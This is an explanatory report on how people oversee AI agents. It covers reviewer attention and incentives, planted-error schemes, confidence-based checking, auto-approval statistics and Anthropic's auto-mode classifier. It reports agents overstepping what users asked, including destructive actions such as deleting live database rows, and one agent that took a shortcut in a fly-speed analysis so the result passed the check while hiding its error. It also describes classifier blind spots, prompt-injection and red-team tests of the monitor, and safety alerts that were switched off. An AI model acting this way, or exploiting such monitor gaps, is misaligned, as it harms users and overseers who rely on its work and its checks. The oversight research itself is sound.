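Another remedy is to schedule checks during the work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) first reports a study of eight people who each attempted five tasks. In five of the 40 attempts, they missed an error, partly because the agent carried on and they expected it to correct itself. In a later experiment with 48 people, checking at chosen intermediate points cut the time to complete tasks by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. Finding an error early keeps the agent from building on it and having to redo the work.

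If the agent revises its plan, the user needs to see what has changed. Three participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study asked for a clearer display of the differences between the old plan and the new one. Without this, a user who approved the original may have to reread the whole plan to find the step that changed.

### Using confidence to choose what to check

Most organisations can't review everything their agents do, so they have to choose what to check. Suppose an airline's agent handles 1,000 refunds, 50 of which go wrong, and the staff have time to check 100. If they pick at random, they will find about a tenth of the failures, or five.

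Now suppose the agent states its confidence in each refund, and the 100 it is least sure of contain 60% of the failures. Staff would find 30 failures by checking those 100. The catch rate, the share of failures that review detects, would rise from 10% to 60% for the same amount of work. This assumes that staff recognise every failure they look at. If they recognised only half, they would find 15, compared with two or three if they checked at random.

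The improvement comes from discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures. Calibration alone does not provide this. An agent that claims 95% confidence in every refund is perfectly calibrated here, because 950 of the 1,000 succeed, but staff have no reason to check one refund before another and are back to finding five failures. An agent that claims 99.9% confidence in sound refunds and 99% in doubtful ones could be badly overconfident and still direct staff to the right cases.

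Calibration helps overseers decide how much to spend on checking. If a calibrated agent is 70% sure that a $210 refund is correct, and a mistake would lose the full amount, the expected loss is 30% of $210, or $63, so a $5 check is worth paying for. An overconfident agent would understate the expected loss, which could make the same check look like a waste of money.

Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and calculating how often the success has the higher confidence. If an agent handles 950 refunds correctly and 50 incorrectly, checking 100 at random would find about 5 failures. Checking the 100 with the lowest confidence would find 30 at a discrimination score of about 0.76 and 24 at a score of 0.7, assuming confidence is no better than chance at ranking refunds within the bottom 100 or within the rest. But an airline would have to measure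 discrimination on its own refunds, because newer models' gains on simulated airline tasks did not carry over to the GAIA questions.

When an agent states its confidence only after finishing, as in the Princeton tests, staff can use it to choose which completed work to review, but it comes too late to prevent an irreversible payment. The airline would also miss the 20 failures outside the bottom 100, in which the agent was confident but wrong. If staff never check refunds outside that group, they cannot tell whether such failures are becoming more common. They could use some of their 100 checks on refunds chosen at random, though they would then find fewer failures overall.

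### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also act on its own uncertainty by stopping to ask a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 500,000 interactive sessions, found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions also increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic attributes this partly to training that places Claude in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming.

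Anthropic also had Claude classify why the agent stopped. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21% of stops were to gather test results or other diagnostic information, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to obtain missing passwords or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. Many of these stops give the user a real decision to make, but a request for a missing password is little evidence of whether the agent can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

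The company interprets the pattern as evidence that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that the model may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures. Complex tasks also involve more decisions, so an agent that chose at random when to ask would still ask more often on them. A better test would check whether the decisions where the agent stopped were more likely to have gone wrong than those where it carried on.

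Users seem willing to answer clarifying questions. Half of the 12 people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study liked being asked them or wanted more, and two wanted them grouped into one interruption. When the agent worked out the price of aquarium passes, it assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed, one because they happened to be watching at that moment and the other because the agent asked. Both then requested the resident price, but the agent failed to provide it.

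## Why dependable agents may get less human review

Logs, plans and stated confidence help with oversight only if someone reviews them. As agents become more dependable, people may review this information less often and understand less of what they see.

People may review dependable agents less for three reasons. They struggle to stay alert for something that rarely happens, they gain less from checking when there are fewer errors to find, and they lose the skill needed to judge the results of a job when they stop doing it themselves. Decades of experiments have studied attention, but the arguments about incentives and skill rest mostly on mathematical models.

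### Watching a system that usually works

Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic account of the attention problem in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing on industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that engineers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she argued that when very little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention to it for more than about half an hour.

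An alarm can replace a person watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails, and people don't check equipment well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. OpenAI had a failure of this kind in October 2026, when a coding agent had safety alerts switched off while the monitor behind them kept running. Making operators keep a log by hand doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

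Bainbridge also thought the job of checking a computer's decisions was close to impossible. A company automates a decision because a computer makes it better or faster than a person can, then asks a person to check it. That person can judge whether the results look acceptable but can't follow each decision as it happens. If people must check the details, she concluded, the computer has to use methods they can understand and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

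Bainbridge's remarks on hidden faults apply particularly to robust agents. An automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault so well that nobody notices it until it is out of control. Similarly, an airline's agent might keep retrying a payment service that has started to time out. Every refund goes through, so nobody investigates until the service stops working. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but an agent scores well on robustness by continuing to work despite faults. The airline could keep the agent robust and still notice the fault if it recorded the retries and had a person or program check them.

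### What the experiments varied

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation over four 30-minute sessions. In the main task, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems and corrected faults. They also had to catch any faults the routine missed.

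In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe what appears to be the first of these experiments, which had 24 participants. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. In one condition, the routine caught 14 faults in every block for half the participants and nine for the other half. In the other, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told all participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

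Participants soon caught most of the faults that the routine missed when its reliability alternated, and over 80% after the fourth block, but detection remained low when reliability stayed constant. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off. People who were used to constant reliability then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than those who were used to alternating reliability.

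Participants monitored a routine that caught 87.5% of faults about as well as one that caught 56.25%. The lack of a significant difference surprised the researchers, but with so few people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Even the better routine missed two faults every ten minutes, so the result is weak evidence about systems that fail once a month. The experiment is good evidence that people stop checking a system whose failure rate is steady, but it is little help in predicting what happens as that rate falls.

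Developers count steadiness as part of reliability. An agent that performs equally well every week may get less scrutiny than one with good and bad weeks, even if both make the same number of mistakes. Repeatable behaviour makes an odd step easier to spot in a log, but it may also make people less inclined to read the log.

The effect seems to require competing work. Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants detected faults very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not reliability varied. Someone employed only to review agents might therefore stay alert through short shifts. But the 30-minute sessions barely reached the limit Bainbridge described. Also, a developer who writes something else while an agent runs is closer to the participants who were also steering and managing fuel.

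A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments examined what happens as automation takes over more of a job. Routine performance improved, but people tended to do worse when the automation broke down and they had to take over. The decline was much steeper in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, as agents do. The experiments varied the amount of automation, not its reliability, but people may well hand more work to systems they find dependable. Most participants were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people perform in any reasonably complex system.

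In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied the accuracy of the AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a software job, judging them only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how good each applicant was at mathematics. He randomly assigned recruiters to receive either no AI help or recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it before the 32 applications that counted. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

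Dell'Acqua found that recruiters given an AI that was 85% accurate put less time and effort into each application than those given one that was 75% accurate. They were also more likely to follow the AI's recommendation automatically, and they judged applicants less accurately. Experienced recruiters accounted for these effects.

The drop in effort is more convincing than the drop in accuracy. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75% AI and 74.4% with the 85% AI. The gap between the two AI groups became statistically significant, though barely, on a measure that also counted recruiters' confidence in their decisions. Besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" and the 75% AI as performing "well", so the wording may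 have caused some of the change. Collins suspects the accuracy result would not replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

Collins also points out that the 85%-accurate AI would have done better if nobody had overruled it. Recruiters made less effort because they relied on it, but they still overruled it often enough to lower accuracy by about ten percentage points. For a simple prediction task, Collins would remove the recruiters. That advice doesn't apply to a person who approves database deletions, because their job is to prevent a rare disaster, not to improve the average decision.

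### Whether less checking is a mistake

People who check a good system less may be acting sensibly. Dell'Acqua's paper includes a model in which the combined accuracy of workers and AI can fall as the AI improves, even though the workers understand the AI perfectly. For example, a recruiter might value a correct decision at $1 and always be able to reach one with 20 cents' worth of effort. If his AI is no better than a coin toss, he checks every application and gets them all right. If it is 90% accurate, checking gains him only 10 cents on average, so he accepts its answers. He is better off, but the share of his decisions that are correct falls from 100% to 90%, which is worse for his employer.

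Qi and Wang (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* because their model includes what workers do with the time they save. As the AI improves, workers who judge its ability correctly put less effort into each project but take on more projects, and total output rises. Better AI can reduce total output only if workers overrate it, and then only over part of the range of AI ability.

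If Qi and Wang are right, accurate measurements of an agent's reliability are a safeguard, because they help people decide how much checking it needs. But total output is a poor measure of oversight when one failure can outweigh thousands of successes. For example, a developer gains little from completing twice as many projects if one of them deletes the customer database.

### The price of a careful reviewer

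An employer can pay workers to check more than they would choose to. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argue that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

A simple version takes a few lines of algebra. An airline pays a reviewer a bonus b for each of its agent's refunds that turns out to be correct. The agent gets a share p of refunds wrong. Checking one costs the reviewer c in time and effort, and always finds and fixes any error. A reviewer who approves a refund without looking earns the bonus with probability 1 − p, so the expected payment is (1 − p)b. A reviewer who checks is certain of the bonus and ends up with b − c. Checking therefore pays when

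b − c ≥ (1 − p)b, or b ≥ c/p.

The table shows what this means when a check costs the reviewer $1.

| Agent's error rate | Smallest bonus that makes checking pay | Errors in 1,000 refunds | Total bonuses for 1,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | 100 | $10,000 |
| 1% | $100 | 10 | $100,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Checking 1,000 refunds takes $1,000 worth of effort in every row. The airline pays far more because it can't see who is checking, and almost every refund earns the bonus anyway. If the reviewer noticed only half the errors, the bonus would have to double again.

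According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational company might delay its use of advanced AI, let the AI work alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the argument to other ways of paying for accuracy. They prove that a fixed reward per correct result must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate, even if the employer verifies only a random sample. More elaborate rules based on accuracy also need payments that grow without limit as p falls, but their proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, that minimum triples for a reviewer who cares only about average pay, while the minimum fixed reward rises a hundredfold.

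The bonus needed to make checking worthwhile depends heavily on the payment rule. Suppose the reviewer earns a bonus only when all 100 refunds in a batch are correct. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who approves the whole batch unread has a 37% chance of earning it. A bonus of about $158 is then enough to make checking the batch worthwhile. That is $1.58 per refund, compared with $100 when each refund is rewarded separately. At a 0.1% error rate, the same batch needs a bonus of about $1,050, or $10.50 per refund, and the airline would need batches of 1,000 to get back to $1.58. Yin and colleagues' proof requires one payment rule to work at every error rate, so it doesn't rule out batches that grow as errors become rarer. A drawback of large batches is that a reviewer who misses one error in 1,000 refunds loses the entire bonus.

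The result also depends on the assumption that pay cannot fall below zero. The threat of a $1,000 loss would make a $1 check worthwhile for the reviewer even at a 0.1% error rate, and the airline would rarely have to impose the loss. Dismissal or the loss of a professional licence can have the same effect. The paradox should therefore be most severe for reviewers with little to lose, such as people who do piecework online, and milder for a surgeon or senior engineer who is held responsible for the result. But these threats only work if someone can discover an error and trace it to the reviewer.

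### Paying people to find planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors instead of relying on the AI's natural ones. The employer picks a random share of tasks, ρ, whose correct answers it already knows, and makes the AI's output wrong on them. Reviewers earn a bonus for each planted error they correct, but they don't know which tasks contain one.

If the airline plants errors in 5% of the refunds it sends for review and pays $20 for each one corrected, checking a refund earns the reviewer $1 on average, just enough to cover the effort. In general, checking is worthwhile when the rate of planted errors times the bonus is at least the cost of the effort (ρb ≥ c). This condition doesn't depend on the agent's error rate, so the same bonus works whether the agent fails on 1% of refunds or 0.1%. For 1,000 refunds, the airline pays $1,000 for 50 planted errors, compared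 with $100,000 under the simple bonus at a 1% error rate. The reviewer also finds the agent's real errors while checking for planted ones.

In the full model, reviewers choose both whether to check and how hard. In the paper's simplest example, their effort equals ρ times the value they place on the bonus, again regardless of how accurate the AI is.

The scheme assumes that reviewers respond rationally to pay, that they know how likely they are to meet a planted error, and that the employer knows how effort translates into accuracy. It also needs planted errors that reviewers can't recognise without checking. If they could, they would correct those and approve everything else unread. Partial recognition does less damage. In simulations by Yin and colleagues, the scheme did somewhat worse when reviewers underestimated the chance of a planted error by a fifth, but it still beat the alternatives.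 The simulated reviewers behaved as the model predicts, however, so these tests don't show how real people would respond.

The most convincing planted errors are real mistakes that the AI made and people later corrected. A very reliable agent makes few of these, and last year's mistakes may not resemble the current model's. Made-up errors are easier to produce in quantity but also easier to recognise as planted. Because agents act, the airline must also make sure it never pays a planted refund. This is manageable when people approve refunds before payment, but harder when they watch an agent work in live systems.

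Bainbridge considered a cruder version of planting errors, making the computer fail more often so that operators stayed alert. She thought this would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system. She cites an experiment in which people with computer help still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer only added to their workload. Planted errors may avoid this loss of trust if the employer reveals them after each review, because an error the employer inserted is no reason to trust the agent less. They also let the employer directly estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, which isn't possible with natural errors when they are very rare.

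### Agents with known weak spots

According to the Wharton summary, Bastani and Cachon's solution is to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. People can then concentrate on the tasks where it is likely to fail.

The bonus formula shows why this helps. If ten errors are scattered unpredictably among 1,000 refunds, checking a refund pays only if the bonus is at least $100. Suppose instead that nine of the ten errors fall among 50 refunds on group bookings, which reviewers can easily identify. The error rate there is 18%, so a bonus of $5.56 is enough. The other 950 refunds contain a single error, and reviewers would need a bonus of $950 to look for it. The airline could review only the group bookings and rely on customers' complaints or planted errors for the rest.

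Good discrimination in an agent's stated confidence has the same effect when its weak spots don't fall into an obvious category. Some reliability work therefore makes oversight less expensive. Raising accuracy evenly across all tasks worsens the incentive problem, while making failures easier to predict eases it. But agents improved far more in accuracy than in discrimination on the GAIA questions. Also, a group of refunds that was safe last month may not be safe after an update.

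### Losing the skill to take over

Even an alert, well-paid reviewer has to know what a correct result looks like. Bainbridge noted that physical skills deteriorate without use and that people find knowledge harder to recall if they seldom need it. An experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may therefore have lost much of her skill. The operator would also have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than normal.

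The operators of the first automated plants had learned by running the process themselves. Bainbridge worried that their successors would lack that experience. Something similar may happen in software, since many of the developers who now review agents' code learned by writing their own.

Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, puts this worry into a formula, within a study of how liability law affects experts who use AI:

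h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here h is the share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill from declining, and π is the share of cases on which the AI fails. Bauer assumes that people learn only from these failures. If φ is how much people learn from each failure and γ is how fast their skill fades when they leave the work to the AI, skill holds steady when learning balances forgetting, which means φπh = γ(1 − h). Solving for h gives the formula.

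Only the ratio of γ to φ matters, so φ can be set to 1. Bauer's figure for software development is a 30% failure rate and h = 0.75, which implies γ = 0.9:

- At π = 0.30, h = 0.9 / (0.30 + 0.9) = 0.75.
- At π = 0.03, h = 0.9 / (0.03 + 0.9) = 0.97.

A tenfold improvement in the AI raises the share of cases developers must handle themselves from three quarters to nearly all. In Bauer's other example, radiology, a 10% failure rate gives h = 0.92. The two occupations are not directly comparable, because the radiology figure implies a different γ, about 1.15. But a 10% failure rate with the software value of γ would give h = 0.90, so most of the difference between the occupations comes from the failure rate.

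Taken literally, the formula implies that a nearly perfect agent should do almost none of the work, which would defeat the purpose of having one. It implies this because it assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures. A developer who writes a program herself presumably learns something even if an agent would have written it correctly. If people learned a tenth as much from each ordinary case as from a failure, the required share would still rise as software agents improved, but it would level off at 90%. Bauer chose his values from published evidence to illustrate the model, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the percentages.

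Direct evidence that people lose skill in this way is thin. Bauer cites a study of experienced doctors who had used AI to find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, they found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before they started using AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, other researchers have disputed that AI caused the decline, and its publishers have issued a correction. The doctors also kept performing colonoscopies throughout, whereas a developer may stop writing a certain kind of code altogether.

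Practice can replace some of the experience with failures that people lose when an agent improves. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on a simulator where that is impractical. Planted errors could give reviewers similar practice. In Bauer's model, three quarters would again be enough if developers saw failures in 30% of the cases they worked through, even if the agent itself failed on 3%. That would take many more planted errors than the airline's 5%, and developers would have to learn as much from them as from real ones.

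Training can't simulate faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted operators to learn general strategies for extreme situations rather than specific responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A company that adopts a dependable agent to save on staff may be reluctant to pay for this training.

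### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output. This applies particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for decisions that people make.

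Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. Participants in the 1992 flight simulation knew that the routine would miss some faults, but those who were used to constant reliability still failed to catch most of them. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require companies to test their overseers with planted errors. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

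Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once the AI does most of the work, or how their employer should reward them for checking it. Both articles have been postponed along with the Act's logging duty, so neither applies yet.

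## Whether users review less as coding agents improve

In the laboratory, people checked automation less closely when it performed consistently, and recruiters put less effort into reviewing applications when their AI was more accurate. Coding agents let researchers look for the same pattern in ordinary work, because a company that runs one can count every approval and interruption. Software engineering also accounts for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's public API.

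### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that experienced Claude Code users use full auto-approval more often than new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. At that time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, and full auto-approval removed these prompts. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of its turns (the stretches of work between stops), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

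People seem to oversee the agent less as they get used to it. An auto-approved command runs before anyone can refuse it, so if it deletes a database, interrupting the agent comes too late to prevent the deletion.

Anthropic instead suggests that people change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience, rather than giving up oversight. On this view, new users have little reason to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. The company therefore advises against rules that would require a person to approve every action.

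The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of watching than it seems, because Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, and a turn may contain many more actions once nobody has to approve them. Suppose a new user's turns contain five actions each and an experienced user's contain 20. If the new user interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user interrupts 9%, the new user interrupts once per 100 actions and the experienced user once per 222, less than half as often.

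Many interruptions aren't checks on the agent's work either. When Claude sorted 500,000 of them by cause, the most common, at 32%, was a user supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Noticing that an agent has hung for five minutes takes much less attention than noticing that its work is wrong.

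Some users don't watch their agents work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One described giving an agent a task, doing something else and coming back to inspect the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while OpenAI's Codex worked. Twelve interviews can't show how common this is.

The figures also partly compare different people. Anthropic included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Anthropic notes that some of the increase may come from people discovering a setting they would always have wanted, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

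Figures for Anthropic's own staff are more relevant, because they cover a period when the agent was improving. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Staff may have checked less or had less to correct. Suppose every intervention fixed a separate mistake. If the agent made ten mistakes per session in August and five in December, the share staff caught rose from 54% to 66%, so oversight improved. If it made ten in both months, the share fell from 54% to 33%. Anthropic reports the number of interventions but not the number of mistakes. Staff also had four more months of practice by December, so even if they did check less, the cause could be habit.

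The timing of another change suggests that users weren't simply responding to better models. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Anthropic observes that the growth was gradual, without jumps when new models came out, and suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. But people may take weeks to notice that a new model is better, which would also make the growth gradual.

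People were also less involved in complex tasks on Anthropic's API, where they had some part in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude estimated them and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so users may stop doing it on long tasks whether or not they trust the agent.

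### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that tested whether people read permission prompts, which approval counts don't show. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

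Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a separate AI model, the classifier, decides whether each action may go ahead. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic's figures are detailed enough to work out how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
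| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Having both the tester and the classifier check each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier stopped alone. The gain was small because the testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier let through, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's results did not depend on session length.

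Fatigue or habit could explain this decline, since the agent was no more reliable at the fiftieth prompt than at the first. But growing trust would produce the same figures, because 50 harmless prompts also give testers evidence that the agent is safe. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been those who clicked fastest.

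The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Developers working on their own projects might catch more. They might also catch less, because people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and real mistakes are usually harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that approval prompts can fail badly, but a poor estimate of how often developers would miss a command that threatened their own databases.

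Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which it takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Since most prompts are probably safe to approve, neither figure measures how carefully people read them.

To test the classifier, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Some came from sessions where an employee had rejected the action. These rejections show that people can catch such actions during real work, but they don't show how many were missed.

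Approval prompts are themselves part of the reason users review poorly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, which the study attributes to the hundreds of prompts a single session can otherwise produce. In 31 of the 105, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt to run a program called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the program will do to the user's files.

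On this account, people turn off approval prompts because answering them is tedious and often pointless, whatever they think of the agent. Incident reports can't be used to tell whether auto-approval raises the risk, though, because they leave out auto-approved sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### Handing approval to a classifier

By June 2026, many users had removed much of their own manual review. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking for approval. Most of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, lets the agent do almost anything, because the agent can write the program itself. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

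Auto mode restores a check on some of Claude's actions without bringing back the prompts. Anthropic explains that Claude can freely read files and edit those inside the project, because the user can undo such edits. Other actions go to the classifier, which reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see Claude's explanations, so Claude can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't see the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

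The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first stage would block an action, the second reasons through the case more carefully. In an early test, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, but it let through 17% of the 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been carefully approving every action.

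When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. With the classifier, users see far fewer prompts, and those that remain are more likely to matter. Users might read these more carefully, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test this.

The company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, but did not change defaults that users had set themselves. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions launched by other programs still started with manual approval.

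Because the default has changed, any later figures may be weaker evidence of what users prefer. In February, users had to change a cautious default to auto-approve everything, but those who now let a classifier approve the agent's actions may never have opened the settings.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

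This comparison covers only sessions that the safety systems flagged. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because agents in auto mode work for longer without a person. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Broad rules still let commands skip the prompts under manual approval, so users may never have been asked to approve some of the harmful actions.

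Outside testers have found fewer weaknesses over time. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted artificial attacks in records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models it tested in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even without auto mode, so most of that resistance came from the models themselves.

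Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. He points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. Anthropic designed the comparisons, sells the product and benefits if agents can run longer. It reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more proposed code changes.

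### What happened to review when output doubled

Besides permission prompts, most software companies have another kind of review, in which a colleague reads a finished piece of work, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of them.

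The company's reviewers could not keep up. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the rise in output | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
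| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed a smaller share of the work but did not do less reviewing. Because the total number of pull requests grew, the number that received a human comment rose by roughly two thirds. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and the number they approved without comment doubled.

Reviewers don't seem to have checked AI-written code less carefully than other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written with AI were as likely as the others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments. This suggests that the decline in review came more from the volume of work than from trust in the agent. The company also chose to send many pull requests to AI reviewers and, late in the period, to approve some automatically. Its managers may have trusted the AI more by then, even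 if individual reviewers did not.

The company kept up with its increased output by letting some work bypass its human reviewers, who did not get faster. Before output rose sharply, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review took at least 63 hours from the first code to completion. In 2026, they took at least 73 hours. The share of changes the company later reversed stayed about the same, although many defects and security problems do not lead to reversals.

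He and colleagues tried to find out whether the extra output came from better models or from developers' growing use of AI. They looked for jumps in output when three new models came out and, as a check, added a fake release date in August 2025, when no model had come out. The fake release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Models, usage and company policy had all changed together, so it is just as hard to say which of them reduced human review.

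*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports similar pressure on developers elsewhere, who blamed AI-assisted work for more and larger pull requests, poor quality, and authors who took too little responsibility for what they submitted. Reviewers became tired, and some reviewed superficially or not at all. Those who used AI to help found it no easier to keep up with the volume. StrongDM, a software company, goes further and instructs its agents that humans must not review code.

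### When a correct result hides a mistake

How closely people review an agent's work may depend more on how often they can see that it has failed than on how often it fails. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. They spent time with a computational biology laboratory that was testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do its routine analyses.

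In one test, an agent had to measure how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method was to average each fly's speed and then average those figures across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

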